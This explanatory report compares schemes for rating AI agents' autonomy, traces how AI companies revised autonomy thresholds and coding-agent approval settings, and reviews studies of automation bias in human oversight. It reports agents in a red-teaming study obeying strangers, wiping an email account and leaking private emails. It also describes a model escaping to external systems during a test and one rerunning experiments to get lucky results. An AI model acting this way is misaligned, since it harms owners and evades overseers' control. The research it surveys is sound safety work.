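Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, also starts from the driving levels but focuses on machines as teammates. A guide dog refuses to cross in front of a car even when its handler tells it to walk, and Mirsky wants AI systems that can disobey instructions for similarly good reasons. Mirsky's scale runs from L0 to L5. At L2, a system handles well-defined parts of a job alone, like a robot vacuum cleaner that maps and cleans a room but needs help with a new obstacle. At L3, it also decides when to return control to a person. Mirsky's example is a surgical robot that stitches a wound and calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding.

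The coding agent is L2 because it asks for help only when a rule about deletions requires it to. It would carry on if it misunderstood the fault or was about to email a customer by mistake. To reach L3, it would have to recognize that it couldn't handle a task and stop, even if no rule required it to.

### Who controls the program

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, sort agents into five tiers by how much of a program's flow the AI model controls. In the lowest tier, the program only prints what the model produces. In the second, the model chooses between two paths written by a programmer. In the third, it chooses which function to run and with what inputs, and in the fourth it also decides which step comes next and whether to continue. In the top tier, it writes and runs new code, and the researchers call this a fully autonomous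 agent.

The coding agent belongs in the top tier according to the table that defines the tiers. The table doesn't mention approval, so the rule about deletions makes no difference. Elsewhere in the paper, however, full autonomy means writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", and the deletion rule could count as such a constraint. The difference matters because Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. Coding agents routinely run code they have just written to test it, so the ban would cover most of them by the table's definition.

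Mitchell and colleagues base their case on a review of 14 values, including safety, privacy and accuracy, in research papers, product marketing, industry surveys and news. They conclude that the risks to people grow as users cede control. Their security argument best explains why they object to agents that write their own code. In the first four tiers, developers decide what code the agent can reach and can, for example, block contact with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code might get around those limits in a way the developers did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues also point to false alarms of nuclear attack that people caught by checking one warning system against another. But they reasoned about the risk in each tier without measuring it, and a fourth-tier agent with a ready-made function for paying invoices could do more damage than a code-writing agent confined to a computer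 with no network connection.

Opponents of full autonomy define it differently. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defines a fully autonomous system as one that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. The coding agent would not count as fully autonomous under this definition, however much code it writes, because a person gave it the fault to work on.

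### Where the five schemes put the coding agent

| Scheme | What sets the level | Coding agent's level | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | How far the design involves the user | 4 of 5 | The user approves only deletions |
| Morris and colleagues | The role the AI takes | 4, on a scale of 0 to 5 | The agent leads and the user guides |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | How much the system does without a person | 3, on a scale of 0 to 5 | It relies on a person for a critical decision |
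| Mirsky | Which decisions the system can make, including when to hand back control | 2, on a scale of 0 to 5 | A fixed rule determines when it asks |
| Mitchell and colleagues | How much of the program the model controls | 5 of 5 | It writes and runs new code |

Small changes to the agent or its setup would affect its ratings differently across the schemes. If the company made the programmer approve every command, the agent would fall on the first three scales but stay at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale. If a better model learned to stop when confused, the agent would rise to L3 on Mirsky's scale, and the programmer would probably be safer. If the company moved the agent to a sealed copy of the server, its five autonomy levels might not change, and only Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy score would fall.

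### Can a low level describe a dangerous system?

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents much more freedom than the coding agent has. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging, a long-term memory and a command line. Each had its own isolated virtual machine and an email account, could use its tools without restriction, and could rewrite its own operating instructions. Some also had administrator rights. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

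Shapira and colleagues put these agents at Mirsky's L2. The agents sent email, ran commands and managed files by themselves, but they could not reliably tell when a task was beyond their ability or when to defer to their owner.

The agents did harm out of proportion to that modest level. A researcher who did not own an agent called Ash told it a made-up password, then asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting an email, so it eventually proposed resetting its whole email account, and did so when the researcher agreed. Ash lost access to its mail, which its owner had to set up again, but the email remained on the provider's server. Another researcher, claiming to be in a hurry, got Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails and the contents of nine that had nothing to do with him. In a third test, which used invented personal details, an agent called Jarvis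 refused to give out a social security number from an email but disclosed it when asked for the full email.

Ash asked before the reset and asked again to confirm, as the coding agent would before a deletion, but the researcher who approved it wasn't Ash's owner. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. Read literally, that definition makes the researcher Ash's user and the approval valid. None of the five sets of levels covers whether an agent can tell its owner from a stranger.

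The study shows that such failures can happen but doesn't measure how often they do. Shapira and colleagues left early-stage software largely unrestricted and encouraged people to break it. The agents also showed little initiative. OpenClaw can wake an agent every 30 minutes to look for work, but the agents rarely used this to pursue a goal and kept requesting instructions, even when their owners had told them to act independently. Bugs in the scheduling software may explain some of this. People started most of the actions, so exercised autonomy was low even though permission was very high. The low autonomy gave little protection, because anyone who could message an agent could start an action.

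A low level can therefore describe a dangerous system. These agents ranked low on Mirsky's scale partly because they did not know their limits, which also made them dangerous. An agent that knows its limits ranks higher and, with the same permissions, is probably safer. Mirsky did not design the scale to measure risk, but a regulator who used it to reserve the strictest duties for L4 and L5 would leave these agents out. Feng and colleagues give a similar warning about their own levels. An agent that can earn money online as soon as its user clicks "approve" is about as risky as one that needs no click.

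### Is autonomy separable from capability?

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) finds a familiar split in definitions of AI autonomy, between freedom from human oversight and ability to act, and grades the two separately.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy regardless of its capability. In their view, earlier frameworks, including that of Morris and colleagues, instead suggest that powerful capabilities belong with high autonomy.

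The two groups disagree less than this implies, since both accept that developers can hold a capable system back. Morris and colleagues write that capability "unlocks" ways of working with AI but does not determine which one people choose, and that a lower level of autonomy may be better for a given task. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also reads their framework as grading autonomy separately from performance.

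Researchers disagree over systems that have more freedom than skill. Morris and colleagues estimate which capabilities make each autonomy level possible or likely to succeed. Their Level 5 assumes an AI that behaves as people want without continuous oversight and knows when to consult them. A September 2025 revision still listed autonomous personal assistants at that level as "not yet unlocked". A few months later, Shapira and colleagues were running agents around the clock with almost no restrictions, using software that its makers call a personal AI assistant. The agents' owners had given them the freedom of Level 5, but the agents lacked the judgement it assumes, so they have no obvious place on a scale that describes successful use.

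How far permission can be separated from capability also depends on who or what decides when the agent asks. A company can put the coding agent's deletion rule in ordinary software that blocks the delete command until the programmer clicks. The rule then works the same way with a weak model or a strong one, as long as the software detects every deletion. The software might miss a script that overwrites a customer file with blanks. If the rule is instead "ask before anything important", like the office assistant's, the user's involvement depends on the model's judgement, so permission and capability can't be fully separated. Feng and colleagues themselves list knowing when to ask as an unsolved problem at Level 4.

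In the test they propose, called assisted evaluation, an agent's level again depends partly on its capability. The test measures how much help an agent needs, which is not quite the same as how much its developer designed it to seek. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the testers run it again with a user who can approve actions, then with one who can also give advice, and so on. The agent's level is the one at which it first reaches the required rate. Suppose the coding agent attempts 100 tasks, five of which require a deletion, and finishes 95 alone but would finish all 100 with approval. If the required rate is 90%, it is at Level 5, but if the rate is 98%, it needs an approver and is at Level 4, even though its design is the same. A better model could also raise the level of another agent that currently needs advice, even if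 its developer changed nothing about when it consults the user.

Even so, it is closer to the definition than most current tests. In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, Lassiter and Bent (2026) report that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which score how well an agent completes set tasks. They agree with Feng and colleagues that this is insufficient and that evaluators should measure how much involvement the agent requests. They give no count to support "most", and their example, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, is a set of descriptions, not a benchmark. But the problem is real, because a benchmark score for the coding agent would show how many faults it can fix, and would be the same whether it normally asks the programmer about every command or none.

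### Schemes that organisations use

ExxonMobil's internal reviews give each system two separate ratings, a capability level from C1 to C5 and an allowed autonomy level from A1 to A5, according to *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026). Reviewers assess capability first, and that rating limits the allowed autonomy, so a C3 system can have no more than A3. They then choose the allowed level by considering the possible damage, whether people can reverse it and who is accountable. Zheng and colleagues criticise Feng and colleagues' scheme because it has no procedure for making these judgements.

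Zheng and colleagues report two systems in use, each allowed one level less autonomy than its capability would permit. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can plan and carry out a whole repair, which makes it C4, but the company allows it only A3 because a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers work through about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It is C3 but may only give advice, at A2, because engineers can't undo installing the wrong equipment down a well. Zheng and colleagues say the two cases demonstrate that the framework manages risk effectively. The cases show that the company can apply the framework, but the paper gives no figures on errors or accidents with and without it.

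ExxonMobil's scheme would divide the coding agent's work differently from all five research scales. At A3, each action must have a person's approval, be reversible, or have some other safeguard. File edits qualify if the company keeps earlier versions, and deletions qualify because the programmer approves them. The emails go out without approval and nobody can recall them, so unless the company adds a safeguard, they belong at A4, where people set goals and limits in advance and no longer supervise each step.

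Other organisations use a single scale. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which covers agents that organisations build for themselves, uses the five user roles of Feng and colleagues to measure autonomy. According to Lassiter and Bent, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a scale with four steps. On the first, the system only makes recommendations; on the second, it acts if a person approves; on the third, it acts unless a person stops it; and on the fourth, it acts entirely alone. These steps are close to the older categories of in, on and out of the loop. The coding agent is on the second step when it deletes data and on the third or fourth when it sends email, depending on whether the programmer can see the message in time to stop it.

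*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has organisations choose an autonomy level for each class of task, so such an agent doesn't have to fit into a single level. Each level corresponds to the rights a system exercises with no person involved at the moment of action, such as using tools, acting or delegating work to other agents. A company could record one level for the coding agent's deletions and another for its emails, and would have to change that record if it dropped the approval step for either.

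## How have AI companies changed their own autonomy thresholds and approval settings?

The companies that build the most capable AI models have set their own autonomy thresholds, and they promise to take certain precautions if a model gains the ability a threshold describes. The first thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind included a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. All three companies have since shifted their attention to a model's ability to do AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI have also changed how often their coding agents ask users for permission.

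### Anthropic's self-replication test

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI safety levels loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs (Anthropic, 2023). The company put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. The table covers only the autonomy part of the policy's main versions.

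| In force from | Autonomy threshold, in short | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Passes half of a set of self-replication tasks | Secure the model against non-state hackers, and pause training until that security is ready |
| October 2024 | Can replace an entry-level remote researcher, or doubles the rate of AI progress | Provide at least the same security, and probably security against governments |
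| March 2025 | The same two abilities, as separate thresholds | For replacement, secure the model against non-state hackers and write a case on misaligned goals; for doubling, secure it at least against governments |
| April 2026, revised in July | Can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or doubles the rate of AI progress | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, test alignment and publish risk reports |

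The 2023 test used tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. In one of the five examples, the model had to write a worm, a program that spreads by itself, and keep it running on a network after the testers shut down the first two machines. In another, it had to retrain an open-source language model to insult anyone who asked about its birthday but otherwise behave normally. The model had ten tries at each task, and a single success counted as a pass. With five tasks, a model could reach the threshold with three successes in fifty tries. Anthropic set the threshold this low to leave a margin between the warning and real danger.

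Anthropic had already tested a model similar to Claude 2 with outside evaluators and judged it below level 3. It also expected to change the test, and called the five tasks placeholders. If a model passed but further analysis showed that it was far from dangerous, Anthropic could write new tasks and resume training after updating the policy.

### From replication to research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) turned the replication threshold into a "checkpoint". The tasks would still take an expert two to eight hours, but they now covered advanced software engineering in general. A model that passed would no longer trigger the level 3 safeguards automatically. Instead, Anthropic would test it further, publish an update and aim to have the stronger security in place or nearly in place. The company explained that it had chosen the original threshold to have one while it learned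 more about the threats. It no longer believed that abilities at the level it had first considered called for level 3 safeguards.

A model would cross the new AI research threshold by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or by dramatically accelerating AI progress. To define dramatic acceleration, the company estimated how fast "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better methods, had grown between 2018 and 2024. Computing power had grown about 4.2 times a year. Better training methods multiplied that by 2.8, and improvements after training multiplied it by another 3, for total growth of roughly 35 times a year. A model would cross the threshold if two years' worth of this growth happened in one year. That would be 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000 times.

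One part of the revision was stricter, requiring Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough below the threshold or treat it as having crossed. At the time, all of its models were officially at level 2. In its running log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) also discloses some lapses from that first year. Its testers had replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks before the policy changed, although one reading of the old text required an update first. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, so they could have understated its abilities. Anthropic judged the risk from this to be low.

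The March 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separated the two research tests and lowered the security expected for the easier one, which was whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. In 2024, Anthropic had expected to need security against governments for either ability, though especially for accelerating research. The 2025 edition called for security against non-state hackers for a model that passed the easier test, plus a written case explaining the risks from models with misaligned goals and how Anthropic had reduced them.

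### The entry-level researcher

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold. It added that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

The main evidence about Opus 4.6 was a survey of 16 employees on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

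METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined this evidence at Anthropic's invitation. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reveals that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The lowest answer on offer was also a probability below 50%, so an employee who saw a 40% chance would have counted as a no. METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. It relied partly on its own tests of the model, and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's evidence alone, it concluded, was inadequate. (Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review under the terms of the pilot, but did not.)

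By April the threshold required a model to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or to double the rate of progress. That month, Anthropic published another staff survey in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, still using the old test of whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One of 18 participants thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Earlier survey numbers had fallen after Anthropic discussed the answers with participants. Anthropic suspected these would too, but did not hold those discussions this time.

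Those five answers would have been awkward for the company under the old wording, but they mattered much less under the new wording, because a model could replace every junior researcher and still be unable to replace a senior one.

Anthropic's automated research tasks were also no longer useful for ruling anything out. Mythos Preview made one language-model training program run about 52 times faster, when the company equated a fourfold speed-up with four to eight hours of expert work. On another task it achieved a 399-fold speed-up, above the 300-fold mark for 40 hours of work. It passed the four-hour and eight-hour marks on every task and missed a 40-hour mark only on building a compiler. These results show the model working well beyond the difficulty at which Anthropic first set its threshold, but they don't prove that it would have passed the replication test, because the tasks differ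 from the 2023 set.

Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos Preview was below the new threshold depended on the judgment of one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to staff and watched how they used the model. Anthropic conceded that it was hard to make the basis for this judgment clear to outsiders, and gave examples of the model's poor work instead. In one, the model sped up a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. A competent junior researcher would know not to do this, but examples chosen to show weaknesses can't establish how often those weaknesses occur.

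### What counts as doubling

Anthropic has had to revise its acceleration test repeatedly. In April 2026 it clarified that the test meant a doubling in the progress of AI capabilities, not in each researcher's output. Twice as much work may not produce twice as much progress, because later discoveries tend to be harder. In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) specified that a model has not crossed the threshold if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall pace is steady or slowing.

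Suppose AI systems have been improving ninefold each year. The easy gains then run out, and the pace would drop to threefold without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. Two years of threefold gains make a ninefold gain, so AI has doubled the rate of progress. But the overall trend shows no change, and the threshold is not met.

Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect the start of a runaway feedback loop. If AI's contribution only offsets a slowdown from other causes, the trend may continue. The threshold is therefore sensible as a warning of sudden acceleration, but it is a poor measure of how much of the research AI does, since in this example AI accounts for half of the progress and the company is still below the threshold.

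In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into its production systems, according to the investor site Webull. It judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, and it held that view with less confidence than before. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary, that the company also disclosed an internal model that scored 62.8% on a test of its ability to substitute for Anthropic's researchers, up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

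### OpenAI moves autonomy off the list

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies, describes the framework as limiting model deployment or development according to risk level. "Model autonomy" was one of the risks OpenAI rated from low to critical. OpenAI's updated *Preparedness Framework* replaced this category with "AI self-improvement" in April 2025. The table paraphrases the two upper levels.

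| Level | Model autonomy, 2023 | AI self-improvement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High | Can carry out new, open-ended machine-learning tasks in a real company's code, as a significant step towards improving itself | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 |
| Critical | Can survive and copy itself in the outside world, escape from the company's systems, or do AI research entirely alone | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months |

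Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could not release a model rated high unless safeguards brought the rating down to medium. In 2025, OpenAI changed the specific requirement for models rated high in self-improvement to stronger security. At the critical level, the company would still stop development until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

OpenAI kept self-replication and long-range autonomy (the ability to work alone for long periods) in its framework, but as "research categories", which it studies without applying the same thresholds. According to The Decoder, a risk now has to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible to count fully. OpenAI judged that long-range autonomy did not yet meet all five criteria. This is a defensible way to choose priorities, but "measurable" is an odd condition for a safety rule, because a danger that nobody can measure well may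 need more caution.

In January 2025, OpenAI rated o3-mini medium for model autonomy, its first model to reach that level. The next level, high, would have restricted release. OpenAI replaced that threshold less than three months later, while its models were still one level below it, and judged the models it released that month to be below the new high threshold.

The company has since added to these rules. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) for its legal duties in California and the European Union. According to this framework, the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, so a model could cross a threshold in one but not the other. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning and began another revision after an unreleased model had reached external systems during a cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's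 *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also said it was tightening network access and permissions across its research systems.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind made a similar change more quietly. Its May 2024 Frontier Safety Framework set an autonomy threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of themselves on rented computers. It also set two thresholds for AI research. A model would reach the lower one by significantly speeding up research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, and the higher one by fully automating research at a fraction of the cost of human labour. The company said at the time that such risks were beyond the capabilities of existing models.

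In February 2025 Google DeepMind dropped the self-copying threshold. It also replaced the example of tripling the pace of research with a test of whether AI progress was accelerating substantially beyond historical rates, which is more open to dispute than a number. The company added thresholds for "instrumental reasoning", roughly a model's ability to understand its own situation and act stealthily enough to undermine human control. It presented them as a response to deceptive alignment, the danger that a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. In some ways this is a better test of dangerous autonomy than the old one, because a model that can deceive its supervisors could undermine their control without escaping to a rented computer. In November 2025 the company reported that Gemini 3 Pro, then its best model, had not reached the research thresholds.

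### Better knowledge, or models too close to the line?

On a charitable reading, the companies set their first thresholds before anyone knew much about the risks, and corrected them as they learned. Anthropic described its 2023 tasks as placeholders. One was to add a feature to a piece of web software, and a model that can do this is not obviously dangerous. The research thresholds also address a possibility the replication test missed, that AI could speed up its own development without leaving the company's computers.

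Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a line in a way that looks harmless, the company will change the line or find another way to ignore the event. In this view, companies should sometimes honour a threshold even when they think it is wrong, because a commitment is meant to bind them when they are in a hurry. Mowshowitz also expects companies to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the line, and thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions.

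The timing supports Mowshowitz's suspicion. Anthropic dropped the entry-level researcher test within weeks of admitting that it could barely rule out that capability, and OpenAI dropped its autonomy category within months of a model reaching its medium level. But the timing would look much the same if the companies were acting in good faith. Flaws in a threshold's definition tend to show up only as models approach it, because nobody has to decide exactly what "replace an entry-level researcher" means before then.

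The duties attached to the entry-level threshold are better evidence of what Anthropic gained by moving it than the dates are. If Anthropic had declared that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, it would have had to have security against non-state hackers and make a written case about misaligned goals. It already had that level of security for other reasons, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. Moving the threshold therefore saved the company little work.

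Anthropic made a larger concession on security. Its 2025 policy required security that could at least withstand attacks by governments if the rate of AI progress doubled. The 2026 policy lists this standard among its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. On its own, the company plans to carry out ambitious security research projects. Anthropic also narrowed its promise to pause training. In 2023 it committed to pausing whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. It now commits to delaying a highly capable model only if it has a clear lead over competitors, or if competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match, though it remains free to pause at other times.

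Anthropic argues that a company that stops alone may leave the field to less careful ones. That reason would apply however well anyone understood autonomy, even if the threshold were perfect. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, concludes that it is better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments the company won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

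### How coding agents stopped asking

While Anthropic and OpenAI were revising their autonomy thresholds, they were also letting their products do more without asking for approval. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. By default, it could read files freely but had to ask before editing them or running commands that might change something. Users could permanently allow particular commands, switch to a mode that accepted all edits, or turn off the approval requests with an option called "dangerously skip permissions".

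OpenAI released its Codex command-line tool in April 2025 with three modes. In "Suggest", the default, the agent needed approval for every file change and command. In "Auto Edit", it could change files without approval but not run commands. In "Full Auto", it could do both without approval, but only within the user's project folder and with no network access. Later that year, OpenAI replaced these modes with "Read Only", "Auto" and "Full Access". The new "Auto" mode let the agent edit files and run commands inside the project folder, but it had to ask before going outside the folder or using the network.

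"Auto" in late 2025 allowed roughly what "Full Auto" had allowed in April. The mode now had a milder name and had gone from an option for confident users to the recommended setting for any project with version control, which keeps earlier copies of files. The technical argument for this is fair, since users can undo most bad edits in such a project. But someone who accepted the recommended setting in both April and December would have gone from approving each command to approving only the exceptions. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, simply renamed its "YOLO mode" (short for "you only live once"), which ran commands without asking, to "auto-run" in 2025.

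In October 2025, Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code. A sandbox is an enclosed environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. Inside those limits, the agent could run commands without asking for approval. Anthropic did this to address "approval fatigue," in which people who see too many requests stop reading them. In the company's own use, the sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%.

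In March 2026 Anthropic introduced "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks any that look dangerous or go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic pointed out that users were already approving 93% of requests. Users may have been approving by reflex, but the rate could also be high because the agent mostly asked to do reasonable things.

A sandbox and a checking model both reduce the number of approval requests, but they leave different decisions to people. A sandbox's limits are settings that a person can read beforehand, and they stay the same when the company releases a new model. In Anthropic's auto mode, a model classifies actions as acceptable or not. If Anthropic replaces that model, the agent may start taking actions it would not have taken before, even though the user has not changed the mode.

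## Does a person who approves or supervises still make the decision?

Many categories of autonomy depend on a person who approves each action, or who watches and can intervene. That person makes a real decision only if they can notice a bad recommendation and stop it. In experiments, people who review a machine's advice correct some of its mistakes, accept others and sometimes reject good advice. They do badly when a mistake looks plausible, and they check less as they get used to a machine that is usually right.

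### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, as when an accountant approves a duplicate invoice because an AI assistant suggested paying it. It can also lead them to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject advice from a machine that is more reliable than they are.

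People also find it hard to keep watching for something that rarely happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of these jumps after the first half hour. Time pressure adds to the problem, because agreeing takes a second while checking may take minutes.

People can become worse at reviewing a system's work as the system improves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier experiments which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose an office assistant prepares 1,000 payments and gets 100 wrong. A wary accountant catches 80 of these, so 20 wrong payments go out. A better version gets only 20 wrong, but the accountant has relaxed and catches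 just 4, so 16 go out. In this example, the company makes slightly fewer errors than before, but the accountant now has almost no effect on what it pays.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in security decisions. (Horowitz is the Pentagon official who briefed reporters on the 2023 weapons directive.) The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, each person did ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then received advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the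 adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with some background, and 16% for those with the most. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by only about 1.7 percentage points, while harder rounds raised it by about 3.5.

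These figures include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance on advice, not excessive reliance. Participants also had good reason to listen to an adviser, because they averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same task in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university.

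| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI's advice was wrong, after adjusting for differences between the groups | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

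The cadets were less than half as likely to make a mistake by following the AI. The last row is less informative than it looks because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. The cadets had AI advice in about 519 of the easier rounds, and the analysis covers 516. A cadet who kept a correct first answer would then count as rejecting good advice. The same problem probably makes the automation bias rates too low, because anyone who had already made the AI's mistake had no reason to switch answers.

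The cadets treated human and AI advisers almost the same, but they changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. But the adviser described as tested was no more likely to be right, so the cadets were trusting the description. Trusting it is sensible if armies describe their systems accurately, but gives little protection if they don't.

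*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports another experiment, which found no automation bias. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from a decision-support system, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Together these studies count against the common claim that people simply defer to machines. But the participants were answering surveys, without the pressure of a waiting commander or an approaching aircraft. The West Point volunteers took a median of 12 minutes and received a small amount of course credit.

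### Drivers who were looking at the road

Researchers have studied supervision for longer in cars, where Level 2 systems steer and control speed while the driver watches. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) gave 20 volunteers in Massachusetts a car for a month. Ten had a system that controlled the car's speed and kept it in its lane. By the end, these drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The sample was small, but the volunteers were driving their normal routes. The change took weeks to appear, so a half-hour test before a car goes on sale would miss it.

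Carmakers try to prevent this with cameras and warnings that keep drivers' eyes on the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested whether that is enough. Drivers supervised a very reliable system on a test track for 30 minutes, then came upon a stationary car or a large bag that the system did not avoid. The researchers had told them about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it. Many had apparently expected the car to deal with it.

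Drivers may behave differently on a motorway than on a test track, and some may have assumed that the researchers would not let them crash. Still, the result is a problem for any rule that checks supervision by where a person is looking, because all 21 drivers would have passed.

### Checking the work of AI models and agents

People who review AI agents' work also look at defects without noticing them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code with a defect that caused a visible failure, or code with a "silent" defect that passed the available checks. The researchers recorded the participants' gaze, heart signals, clicks and typing as well as their results.

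Participants readily found the defects that caused visible failures but often missed the silent ones while remaining highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, Dissanayake and colleagues heard how checking can lapse. One person examined the system's work at first, then decided that it was doing a good job and stopped. A log of a long exchange with an agent would show an active person in the loop, but another interviewee said that such an exchange could be mindless if the replies were mostly "yes", "no" and "fix this".

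Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but important errors when they read the usual list of the agent's steps. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

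Doctors are a better test of professional judgement. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But they were much more willing to accept the model's advice, right or wrong, when a citation supported it. The share of correct recommendations they adopted rose from 34% to 77%, while the share of incorrect ones they resisted fell from 92% to 35%. The physicians judged whether a source supported the answer, so those already inclined to agree may have rated the sources more generously.

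*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when the recommendations came with visual explanations.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists read lung samples. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 32 observations, or 0.6% of the total. That low rate is good for patients, but it is a poor measure of how well the pathologists caught the model's mistakes, because the total includes all the cases in which the model was right. If a model is wrong in one case in 100 and reviewers accept half its mistakes, the accepted mistakes affect only 0.5% of all cases.

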